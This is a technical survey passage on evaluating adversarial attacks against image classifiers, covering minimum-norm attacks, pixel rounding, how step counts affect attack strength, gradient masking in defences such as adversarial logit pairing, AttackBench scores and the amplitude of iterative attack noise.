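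PGD uses extra steps to raise the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack uses them to bring an already misclassified image closer to the original. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of attack on ImageNet in *Walking on the Edge*. They ran BIM at several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Going from 20 to 100 steps left the average L2 norm of these perturbations at 4.90, but cut the average for DDN, a minimum-norm attack, from 1.18 to 0.43.

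Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table lists the mean L2 norm of the successful perturbations, and the success rate where it was below 100%.

| Attack | Steps allowed | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100 | 1.969 (75.4%) | 0.180 (99.7%) | 0.380 (98.5%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4 × 25 | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
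| DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 (99.6%) |
| DDN | 300 | 1.436 | 0.149 | 0.375 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack depends heavily on a long run, but increasing DDN's steps from 100 to 1,000 shortened its perturbations by only 2% to 6%. The long Carlini–Wagner run averaged 21,309 gradients per image on ImageNet, even though it stopped early on many images. It took over 35 hours for the 1,000 images, while 100-step DDN took less than 10 minutes.

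Small differences in perturbation length can still affect the accuracy curve. On the digits, 1,000-step DDN found perturbations 2% longer than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 45.2% under DDN and 42.1% under Carlini–Wagner, because many images lie about that far from the decision boundary. Using the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered accuracy to 40.8%.

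The success rate is a poor check on whether a minimum-norm attack has finished, because it can reach 100% long before the distances settle. The median distance is more informative, and it should stop changing as steps are added. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) scores each attack by how close its whole accuracy curve comes to the lowest curve obtained by combining all the tested attacks.

### When rounding removes the perturbation

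Attacks usually treat pixel values as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. If an attack changes a pixel from 100 to 100.3, rounding returns it to 100. Rounding therefore erases any perturbation that changes every value by less than 0.5.

The L2 norms in the table are small enough for rounding to matter. The ImageNet network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.36, spread evenly over them, changes each value by less than 0.2 levels. Rounding would remove any evenly spread perturbation with a norm below about 1.02. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of their larger changes survive, but the rounded image may no longer fool the classifier.

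FGSM avoids the rounding problem when its budget is a whole number of levels, because every changed value lands on another whole level. BIM also avoids it when it starts from the original image and takes steps of one level. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM even at ε = 0.1, which is 25.5 levels. They could not ignore rounding in their own attacks because their perturbations were much smaller.

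Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks on ImageNet twice, once allowing any pixel value and once allowing only whole-number levels. The table shows how often each attack caused an error with a perturbation whose L2 norm was at most 1. Their own attack, boundary projection, quickly crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it toward the original image.

| Attack | Steps | Free pixel values | Whole levels |
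|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with L2 steps | 100 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5 × 20 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| DDN | 100 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 20 | 100% | 96% |

Most of these attacks still fooled the network on nearly every image, but with larger perturbations than before. DDN and boundary projection are affected least because they round after every step, which lets later steps correct the damage. For 100-step boundary projection, rounding only at the end gave an average L2 norm of 1.43, rounding at every step gave 0.32, and adjusting the step lengths to allow for the rounding gave 0.28. However, on images of this size, rounding at every step tends to cancel any update with a norm below 0.1.

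Some published distances are impossible in an 8-bit image. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 0.0004, which is about a tenth of a pixel level. On one network, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. This is a valid comparison of two optimisers on real-valued inputs, but an attacker could not save any of those images in an ordinary 8-bit file. For 8-bit images, an L∞ accuracy curve can change only at whole pixel levels.

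How a program converts the values also matters. *DMS* (2024) distinguishes rounding to the nearest level from truncation, which drops the fraction. Truncation turns 100.4 into 100 and 99.6 into 99, so it removes small increases but enlarges small decreases to a full level. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that the network's own scaling of its input adds another error, because converting an attacked input to a valid image and back does not return the same numbers.

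The check is simple and should come before any success rate or distance goes into a report:

1. Convert the attacked image to the 0-to-255 scale, round it and clip it.
2. Save it in a lossless format such as PNG and load it again through the classifier's normal input code.
3. Classify the loaded image, and count the attack as a success only if the label is still wrong.
4. Measure the perturbation again, since rounding changes its length.

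If an image fails the check, the attacker can often repair it. Carlini and Wagner use a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and this never failed in their experiments. *DMS* uses the gradient to decide which way to round each value. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) also chooses whether to round each pixel up or down, looking for the combination that is hardest to detect while the label stays wrong. A larger κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, or a slightly larger overshoot in DeepFool, leaves some margin but makes the perturbation longer.

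## How the number of steps changes the strength of the attack

Running a white-box attack for more steps can't weaken it as long as it returns the best image it has found, because it can still return any image from the shorter run. How much the extra steps help depends on the model. DeepFool usually fools an ordinary network in fewer than three steps. At least one published defence, however, looked strong mainly because its developers had tested it against an attack with only 20 steps.

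### Early comparisons

In their 2016 paper on attacks in the physical world, Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM against an ordinary Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed almost the same up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to nearly zero at ε = 128. BIM was stronger than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels but did not improve at larger ones.

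FGSM catches up with BIM at large budgets because its noise eventually makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. BIM's changes are finer and leave the content visible. However, a budget of 128 levels is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so a perfect attack would also bring accuracy close to zero there, and BIM's plateau is a failure of the attack. The rule for choosing BIM's step count may partly explain this failure, since it leaves little room for changes of direction. The rule also raised the count from two or three steps at ε = 2 to 132 at ε = 128, so the curves do not separate the effect of more steps from that of a larger budget.

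Mądry and colleagues kept the budget fixed at 8 levels when they attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Non-targeted attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |
| PGD on the margin loss | 30 | 46.8% |

The first step lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31.2 points, the next six by 6.1 points and the next thirteen by 4.2 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because FGSM starts at the original image and PGD starts at a random point. Gowal and colleagues later used ordinary PGD with 180 runs of 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to 44.51%. The 20-step attack had therefore come within about 1.3 points of a search that used 9,000 times as many gradients.

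The digit classifier from the same study lost accuracy more slowly as the number of steps increased. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, and going from 40 to 100 steps still lowered it by 1.4 points. An attack with enough steps for one model may have too few for another, even when the same researchers trained both models with the same method.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing as a defence for ImageNet classifiers. Training minimises

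J(x, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x + δ))

where z(x) is the list of logits for a clean image, z(x + δ) is the list for an attacked version of it, D measures the distance between the two lists, and λ is a weight. The second term penalises the network whenever an attack shifts its logits. The developers reported 27.9% accuracy under a white-box attack with ε = 16, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Both figures are for targeted attacks.

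Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that the developers had released. They started with the developers' own evaluation code, in which PGD took 20 steps by default, and found that raising this number to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. At ε = 16, the results were:

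| Attack | Images still classified correctly | Images classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, random wrong class | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Non-targeted | 0.1% | |

Only the targeted result is directly relevant to the developers' claim. Engstrom and colleagues point out that resisting targeted attacks is a weaker form of robustness than resisting non-targeted ones, because a network that resists attacks targeting a random class may still be fooled when the target is a similar class.

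Plots of the loss around test images showed that, near some images, the loss was lower and the surface bumpier on a network trained with logit pairing than on an ordinary network. PGD generally needed more steps to converge on the defended network, but at ε = 16 it still reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues identify two ways the method differs from ordinary adversarial training. The first term of the formula is the loss on clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on the loss on attacked images. The developers also generated δ with targeted attacks, so the network never trained against the perturbation that raised its loss most.

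The developers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% is therefore between different networks, but the drop between 20 and 100 steps was measured on the same network.

### When more steps are not enough

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, followed up with more models and a wider search. They varied PGD's step size and number of steps together, picked strong settings, and then added random restarts. Besides adversarial logit pairing, they tested two methods from the same proposal that need less computation. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises large logits.

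The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images per dataset. The attacks were non-targeted on digits and CIFAR-10, and targeted on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and defence | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
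| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On the digits, with a budget of 76.5 levels, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels, and the strongest repeated those 200 steps from 10,000 random starts, or two million gradients per image. On the other two datasets, with a budget of 16 levels, the attack was increased from 10 steps of 2 levels to 400 steps of 4 levels, and then to 400 steps from each of 100 starts.

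A weak attack can rank defences incorrectly as well as overstate their robustness. Under default PGD, logit squeezing looked more robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, as did the released logit-pairing model on Tiny ImageNet, but the strongest attack reversed both rankings.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, most of the drop came from the longer runs with larger steps. On the digits, the restarts contributed at least as much. With logit squeezing, the restarts removed 34 of the 39 points of accuracy that remained after 200 large steps. For a related defence, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts on single images and found images on which only a few starts reached a high loss. Mądry and colleagues had seen no such outliers in a similar experiment, but they had tested only ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their conclusion that one PGD run does about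 as well as another doesn't apply to every defence.

Adversarial logit pairing did somewhat better than related methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the best model with adversarial training alone kept 7.3%. Mosbach and colleagues could not determine whether the difference came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that their attack had not fully overcome. They also note that Engstrom and colleagues tested only one model, which used logit pairing without adversarial training, although the method's developers had mainly recommended combining the two.

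### Gradient masking

These defences show gradient masking, which Kurakin and colleagues describe in their contest report as making the attacker's optimiser fail without substantially moving the class boundaries. A model can mask its gradients by including operations with no derivative, having a zero gradient almost everywhere, or having gradients that point away from the boundary. Some developers do this on purpose, for example by replacing smooth functions with hard thresholds, but it is also an unintended result of many forms of adversarial training.

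A classifier with a single pixel value shows how small a change is enough. Suppose the margin is 0.5 − δ, and the attacker can choose any δ between −1 and 1. BIM raises δ and succeeds as soon as it passes 0.5. Now suppose training adds a small ripple:

m(δ) = 0.5 − δ + 0.1 sin(20δ)

The ripple changes the margin by at most 0.1 and moves the boundary only from 0.5 to 0.48, but the slope at the starting point is now +1 instead of −1, so an attacker following the gradient lowers δ. With small steps, BIM moves to about −0.05, where the margin is 0.47, and stays there. Neither more steps nor a larger budget would help. PGD with small steps succeeds from any starting point above 0.37. About 32% of starting points are in that range, so at least one of ten random starts would succeed 98% of the time. An attacker could also compute the perturbation on the model without the ripple, which gives δ =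 1 and fools both models.

Several signs of gradient masking follow from the same argument. If another method finds a better perturbation within the same budget, the attack missed it and the reported robustness is too high.

If FGSM beats a many-step attack, the many-step attack has failed to find a stronger image within its budget, since the FGSM image also lies within that budget. On the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the many-step attack was stronger, as expected, with 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps and 56.1% under FGSM. The ImageNet curves from 2016 show an exception, since FGSM can be stronger on an ordinary network when the budget is large enough to destroy the picture.

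If a larger ε does not lower accuracy, the attack is probably too weak. Accuracy should keep falling as ε grows, because every image allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16. Once ε reaches half the pixel range, the attacker can make every picture the same grey, so accuracy should be no better than always guessing the same class. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its developers had tested the model only with FGSM.

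A white-box attack, which uses the model's own gradients, should do at least as well as a transfer attack, which uses another model's. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, seven-step PGD was stronger with the classifier's own gradients, as expected, leaving 50.0% accuracy compared with 64.2% when it used gradients from an independently trained copy.

Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates a direction from the model's outputs instead of computing gradients. On digits, it reduced the accuracy of the logit-squeezing model to 54.1%, whereas default PGD reduced it to 70.6%.

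If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack is unfinished, whether or not the model masks its gradients. It may just need more steps, as attacks on models trained with adversarial logit pairing did.

Passing these tests does not prove that a model is robust. In the one-pixel example, FGSM moves to δ = −1 and does worse than BIM, and BIM's loss levels off well before the end of a long run. The model would therefore pass two of the tests, even though a perturbation well within the budget causes an error.

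### A test case from 2026

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time at random, and receives a reward if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of non-targeted PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. On unattacked images, its accuracy was 88.50%, about two points lower than that of the ordinarily trained network.

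The attack had an L2 budget of 7.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is very large for a 32×32 picture. Spread evenly, it would change every pixel value by 32 levels. Accuracy in per cent barely responded to the size of the budget:

| L2 budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.88 | 53.86 | 25.37 | 17.59 | 14.26 | 11.21 | 5.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.98 | 71.17 | 70.11 | 69.05 | 65.52 | 60.75 | 55.77 |

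The reinforcement-learning model lost only 19 points when the budget was 28 times as large. This matches the second sign of masking, although Zou and colleagues call it a graceful decline.

In the transfer test, perturbations computed on the ordinarily trained network reduced the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy to 8.29%, while perturbations computed from the reinforcement-learning model's own gradients left it at 48.84%.

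Results from Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Under AutoAttack, the model's accuracy was 16.71% after Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 13.73% after the targeted version. Square Attack then lowered it to 11.96% by fooling the model on some images that the gradient attacks had missed. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy was similar, at 15.42% after the first attack and 11.6% after Square Attack, so reinforcement learning alone gave almost no advantage against these stronger attacks.

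The study's L∞ results show that its main attack, which used an L2 budget, was weak. On a CIFAR-10 image, any perturbation within an L∞ budget of 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most 3.48, so it also fits within an L2 budget of 3.5. PGD reduced the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy to 4.18% in 100 steps with the L∞ budget, but only to 65.52% in 250 steps with the larger L2 budget. The L2 attack therefore missed errors on most of the test images, even though it took more steps.

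It was also weak against the ordinary network. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it left the network with 53.86% accuracy, whereas the slower attacks of Rony and colleagues left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 0.2% or less. An ordinary ResNet-18 still had 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, and adversarial training appeared to make it less robust, lowering its accuracy to 28.47%. Zou and colleagues attribute the ResNet's result to smoother features in deeper networks. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients are a more likely explanation, since this network classified 99.91% of its training images correctly and was probably extremely confident. Running the same attack on the margin loss would help show which explanation is right.

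Zou and colleagues report neither a one-step attack nor a curve of the loss against the number of steps, so two of the signs remain unchecked. During the attack, the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning model. Gradients that keep reversing suggest that the attack is overshooting. If so, smaller steps would be a better remedy than more steps of the same size.

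The researchers themselves conclude that reinforcement learning hides errors without removing them, and recommend combining it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the combination was about one point less accurate than adversarial training alone under Auto-PGD, but about one point more accurate after the rest of AutoAttack. The gain on CIFAR-10 may be real, but transfer attacks were still much stronger than attacks using the combined model's own gradients, so its 48.63% accuracy under L2 PGD also overstates its robustness.

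### AttackBench

The number of steps is one of several factors that determine an attack's strength, and AttackBench makes it possible to compare them. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original developers' code. They ran non-targeted versions of all of them against five CIFAR-10 models, and of a selection against four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 steps.

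The benchmark scores an attack by its accuracy curve. Let A be the area under the curve that the attack produces, and A* the area under the lowest curve obtainable by taking the best result of any attack for each image. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the combined attack fools the model on every image. If the model's clean accuracy is ρ, the attack's score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

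An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that always matches the best known perturbation scores 1, or 100%. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 levels, so ρε₀ is 9. If A is 4.5 and A* is 3, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. The final score, called global optimality, is the average over all models. It depends on which attacks are compared, so adding a stronger attack would lower the scores of the old ones.

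Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD have to run at several budgets to find the smallest one that works, and these runs share the 2,000 passes. In the L∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, the scores were:

| Attack | Backward passes per image | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, weakest of five similar versions | 20 | 62.9% |
| BIM, Foolbox version | 989 | 94.6% |
| Auto-PGD, original version | 755 | 97.5% |
| Auto-PGD, ART version | 504 | 77.5% |

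Repeated steps account for most of the gap between FGSM and Auto-PGD, and the adaptive step size adds about three points. The attacks differ in how large a perturbation they need. When FGSM could use any perturbation budget, it fooled the models on 97.6% of images, so it looks much better by success rate alone.

The ART library's version of Auto-PGD loses 20 points compared with the original, more than half of what the original gains over FGSM. Cinà and colleagues traced a similar loss under the L1 norm, from 90.9% to about 26%, to a default setting that makes the ART version start each attack five times, while the original starts it once. If a run takes 100 steps, one start takes 200 passes and five take 1,000, so the attack can try only two perturbation budgets instead of ten before it reaches the limit. The loss occurs because the benchmark counts the passes from every start toward that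 limit. At a single fixed perturbation budget with no limit on computation, the extra starts would make the attack stronger.

The default loss mattered even more on ImageNet. The original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% under the L∞ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original defaulted to cross-entropy and AdvLib to the DLR loss. They did not test the two losses in otherwise identical code, but the large gap fits the earlier evidence on vanishing gradients. Adding steps while keeping cross-entropy would have been very unlikely to close the 58-point gap.

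Some implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB also waste backward passes by computing the gradients of two logits separately, when one pass could give the gradient of their difference. Implementations of other attacks contain errors that can make them crash while processing a batch of images, such as TorchAttacks' DeepFool and Foolbox's version of FMN for the L0 norm, which counts changed pixel values. Unsuitable defaults are harder to notice than crashes because the attack still produces a plausible number. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore advise users to audit an implementation before relying on it. They also maintain a public ranking of the attacks so that users can choose a version that has performed well.

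None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. None scored 100%, so even with about 1,000 steps, every attack missed some perturbations that another attack found.

### From 10 to 1,000 steps

Liu and colleagues compared SDM, their attack that changes its loss function in stages, with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and Auto-PGD at seven step counts between 10 and 1,000. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. SDM had the highest success rate at all seven. Auto-PGD performed poorly at 20 steps or fewer, but it improved most steeply as the steps increased and levelled off only after 500.

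Much of Auto-PGD's slow start comes from how the researchers divided its steps. They counted steps across all restarts, using five restarts for totals up to 100 and ten for larger totals. "Ten steps" therefore means five separate runs of two steps, and "500 steps" means ten runs of 50. Two steps are too few for Auto-PGD to explore the box with large steps and then refine the result with small ones. The comparison shows that restarts are a poor use of steps when the total is very small, but not how a single ten-step run of Auto-PGD would have done.

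The table gives SDM's non-targeted success rates, in per cent, at four step counts. The rates include images that the models misclassified without any attack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images.

| Model | SDM, 10 steps | SDM, 20 | SDM, 50 | SDM, 500 | PGD, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, standard training against attacks | 56.87 | 58.34 | 58.65 | 58.79 | 56.55 |
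| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, MART | 52.78 | 54.21 | 54.36 | 54.43 | 48.47 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, standard training against attacks | 79.89 | 81.24 | 81.41 | 81.47 | 77.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, MART | 77.25 | 78.32 | 78.37 | 78.44 | 73.37 |
| Average of all eight models tested | 67.2 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 64.4 |

On these models, going from 10 to 20 steps raised SDM's average success rate by 1.4 percentage points. The next 30 steps added less than 0.2 points, and the 450 after that added less than 0.1.

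SDM with 10 steps also beat PGD with 500 on all eight models, so the way an attack uses a small number of steps can matter more than having 50 times as many. SDM's 10-step average equalled that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with 500 steps. The 10-step figures slightly overstate SDM's strength, because Liu and colleagues tuned the division of the steps on these same models. The other division did 3.4 points worse on average, which would put it slightly behind 500-step PGD.

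Liu and colleagues also attacked five robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, plus one CLIP model without robust training. They used 100 steps and ε = 8/255, twice the budget that RobustBench uses for its ImageNet ranking. Subtracting the success rates from 100% gives these robust accuracies:

| Model | No attack | PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 32.22% | 30.56% |
| Swin-L | 78.62% | 32.68% | 29.69% |
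| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.44% | 24.97% | 23.71% |
| XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 20.39% | 19.17% |
| ViT-B | 68.38% | 9.13% | 7.73% |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32, no robust training | 51.24% | 2.45% | 0.75% |

Even the strongest of these models misclassified about 70% of the images at this budget. Swin-L ranked first under PGD and ConvNeXt-L under SDM, although both attacks took the same number of steps. Full AutoAttack, which the researchers ran only on Swin-L, reduced its accuracy to 29.48%, slightly lower than SDM did. AutoAttack took nearly 112 hours on one graphics processor, while SDM took about three.

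### When to stop adding steps

The evidence supports a simple stopping rule, provided that a flat curve leads to a different kind of test and not straight to a final figure:

1. Choose a step size and number of steps whose product is at least 2ε, and keep the best image from each run.
2. Double the number of steps until another doubling lowers robust accuracy by much less than the smallest difference that matters. For a claim that one defence beats another by two points, a further drop of one point is too much, but a drop of 0.1 is acceptable.
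3. Hold the number of steps fixed and change something else. Try a much larger and a much smaller step size, a margin-based loss, ten or more restarts, and perturbations from another model.
4. If one of these changes lowers accuracy noticeably, adopt it and return to instruction 2.
5. Count an image as robust only if every run failed on it.

Under this rule, seven steps would be too few for the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, because going to 20 lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. SDM could stop at 20 to 50 steps on the models compared above. Following the third instruction would have exposed the problem with the digit model that used logit squeezing, since a larger step size and restarts found errors on most of the images that the model still classified correctly under default PGD. Ten restarts may still be too few for such a model. If accuracy keeps falling as restarts increase,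 the evaluator should keep adding them or report the figure only as an upper limit on robust accuracy.

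## How the number of steps changes the look of the noise

Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 paper on attacks in the physical world compared images attacked with FGSM and with iterative methods at ε = 32, and described the iterative noise as finer. "Finer" could mean that the pixels change less, that the pattern has more small detail, or that people notice it less. Extra steps may affect these three differently. They usually make pixels change less if the attacker divides a fixed distance among them, but can make pixels change more if the step size stays the same as steps are added. There is little testing of whether extra steps also make the noise smoother. The effects of the model and its training data on smoothness are much better documented.

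### Amplitude, smoothness and visibility

The amplitude of the noise is how much the pixels change. The L∞ norm gives only the largest change, so a better measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values n:

RMS = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

Some papers report the mean absolute change instead, which is never larger than the RMS change.

Noise is smoother when the changes at neighbouring pixels are more similar. One measure of smoothness is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring changes. Another is the share of the noise's energy at high spatial frequencies, which can be computed with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). For a row of eight pixels, the DCT expresses the eight changes as a weighted sum of eight cosine waves. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest switches sign from each pixel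 to the next. The row's energy is the sum of its squared changes, which equals the sum of the squared weights.

| Changes in a row of eight pixels | RMS change | Total variation | Total variation ÷ RMS | Energy in the four fastest waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, −8, −8, −8, −8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8% |
| 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8 | 8 | 112 | 14 | 92% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 92% |

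The faint alternating pattern has a lower total variation than the smooth one only because its changes are so small. Comparing the smoothness of two attacks' noise therefore requires dividing total variation by amplitude. The energy share doesn't need this correction. It averages 50% for random noise in which every pixel changes independently.

The same transform works on two-dimensional blocks. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which have 64 frequencies, and counts roughly the upper half as high.

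The visibility of noise depends on the picture, the screen and the viewer as well as on the noise itself, so it can't be calculated from the noise alone. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues point out in *Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?* that noise with the same L∞ norm can differ in visibility. Changing one pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε give the same norm, but the second change is much easier to see. They use the mean absolute change as a guide to visibility, which is reasonable when comparing noise with similar patterns.

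Amplitude and smoothness are both poor guides to which of two different noise patterns is easier to see. According to *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people easily notice noise concentrated at low frequencies even when its norm is small. Maiya and colleagues, however, found low-frequency noise imperceptible on their larger datasets, and gave example pictures. Their budget may explain part of the disagreement, since they allowed a change of only 4 levels on ImageNet.

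### How opposite steps cancel

FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, except where the loss gradient is zero or clipping to the valid range reduces the change. Without these exceptions, the RMS change equals ε.

Now suppose the attacker starts from the original image and takes T steps of size α = ε/T. If a pixel value moves up P times and down N times, its total change is

ε(P − N)/T

After T steps of size ε/T, the total change to a pixel takes one of T + 1 values between −ε and ε. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6 pixel levels, and the possible changes are −16, −12.8, −9.6 and so on up to 16. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels above its original value. The second pixel in the two-pixel example moved back and forth in this way.

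The typical amount of cancellation depends on how often the signs at different steps agree. Write the sign of a pixel's move at step t as s_t, which is +1 or −1, and assume that both signs are equally common. Let c be the correlation between the signs at two different steps, computed over all pixels. It is 1 if every pixel always keeps moving the same way and 0 if the signs are unrelated. The average of the squared sum is

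average of (s₁ + … + s_T)² = T + T(T − 1)c

The T comes from each sign multiplied by itself, and the other term comes from the T(T − 1) products of signs at different steps. Multiplying by α² = ε²/T² and taking the square root gives

RMS = ε √(1/T + c(1 − 1/T))

For ε = 16, T = 10 and c = 0.2, the RMS change is 16 × √0.28, or about 8.5 levels, compared with 16 for FGSM. The table gives the RMS change for other values.

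| Steps T | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 16 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 11.6 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 16 |

When c is positive, the RMS change approaches ε√c as the number of steps grows, so most of the reduction comes from the first few steps. At c = 0.2, going from one step to ten reduces the RMS change by 7.5 levels, and the next 90 steps reduce it by only about 1.2 more.

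This idealised model uses one correlation for every pair of steps, although gradients at neighbouring steps are probably more alike than gradients at distant steps. It also ignores zero derivatives and clipping to valid values. In addition, c can change with T, because shorter steps put consecutive images closer together. The table therefore does not predict results for any particular network.

### Measured agreement between steps

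Zhang and colleagues measured the mean absolute change in pixel values for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using the same ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 1.6. Each attack used the combined logits of three networks. The mean change for BIM was only 3.2 to 3.3 levels.

If every sign came from a coin toss, the average change would be 3.9 levels. The measured change is slightly smaller, giving a c of about −0.03. Clipping to valid values may account for part of the difference, so the signs were probably almost unrelated from step to step. A non-targeted attack on a single network might behave differently, but Tramèr and colleagues found low cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations on an ordinary network, which also suggests little agreement between steps.

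Momentum greatly reduces the cancellation. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) add each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and step along the sign of the total, which a single contrary gradient often doesn't reverse. They found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions than BIM's did, and suggested that this increases the L2 norm of the noise.

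Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this suggestion. With momentum, the mean absolute change was 9.7 to 9.9 levels, about three times BIM's. The RMS change must be at least as large as the mean absolute change, so c must have been about 0.3 or more. The larger change barely improved white-box strength, with an average targeted success rate on the attacked networks of 92.0% with momentum and 91.2% without. Most of the movement that BIM cancels was therefore unnecessary for fooling the networks whose gradients it used.

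In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023) report similar amplitudes for non-targeted attacks. With the same ε and T, five momentum-based attacks changed the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by an average of 10 to 11 levels. The researchers attribute the gap between this average and 16 to frequent reversals, and state that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of the run.

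If more than half of the pixels were reversing at the end of the run, fewer must have reversed earlier. A mean change of 10 levels means that the average pixel ends at least 6.25 steps away from its original value, so at most 1.9 of its ten steps went the opposite way. Each of those steps can cause at most two reversals. Ignoring clipping to valid values, this limits reversals to about 42% of the pixels per step on average.

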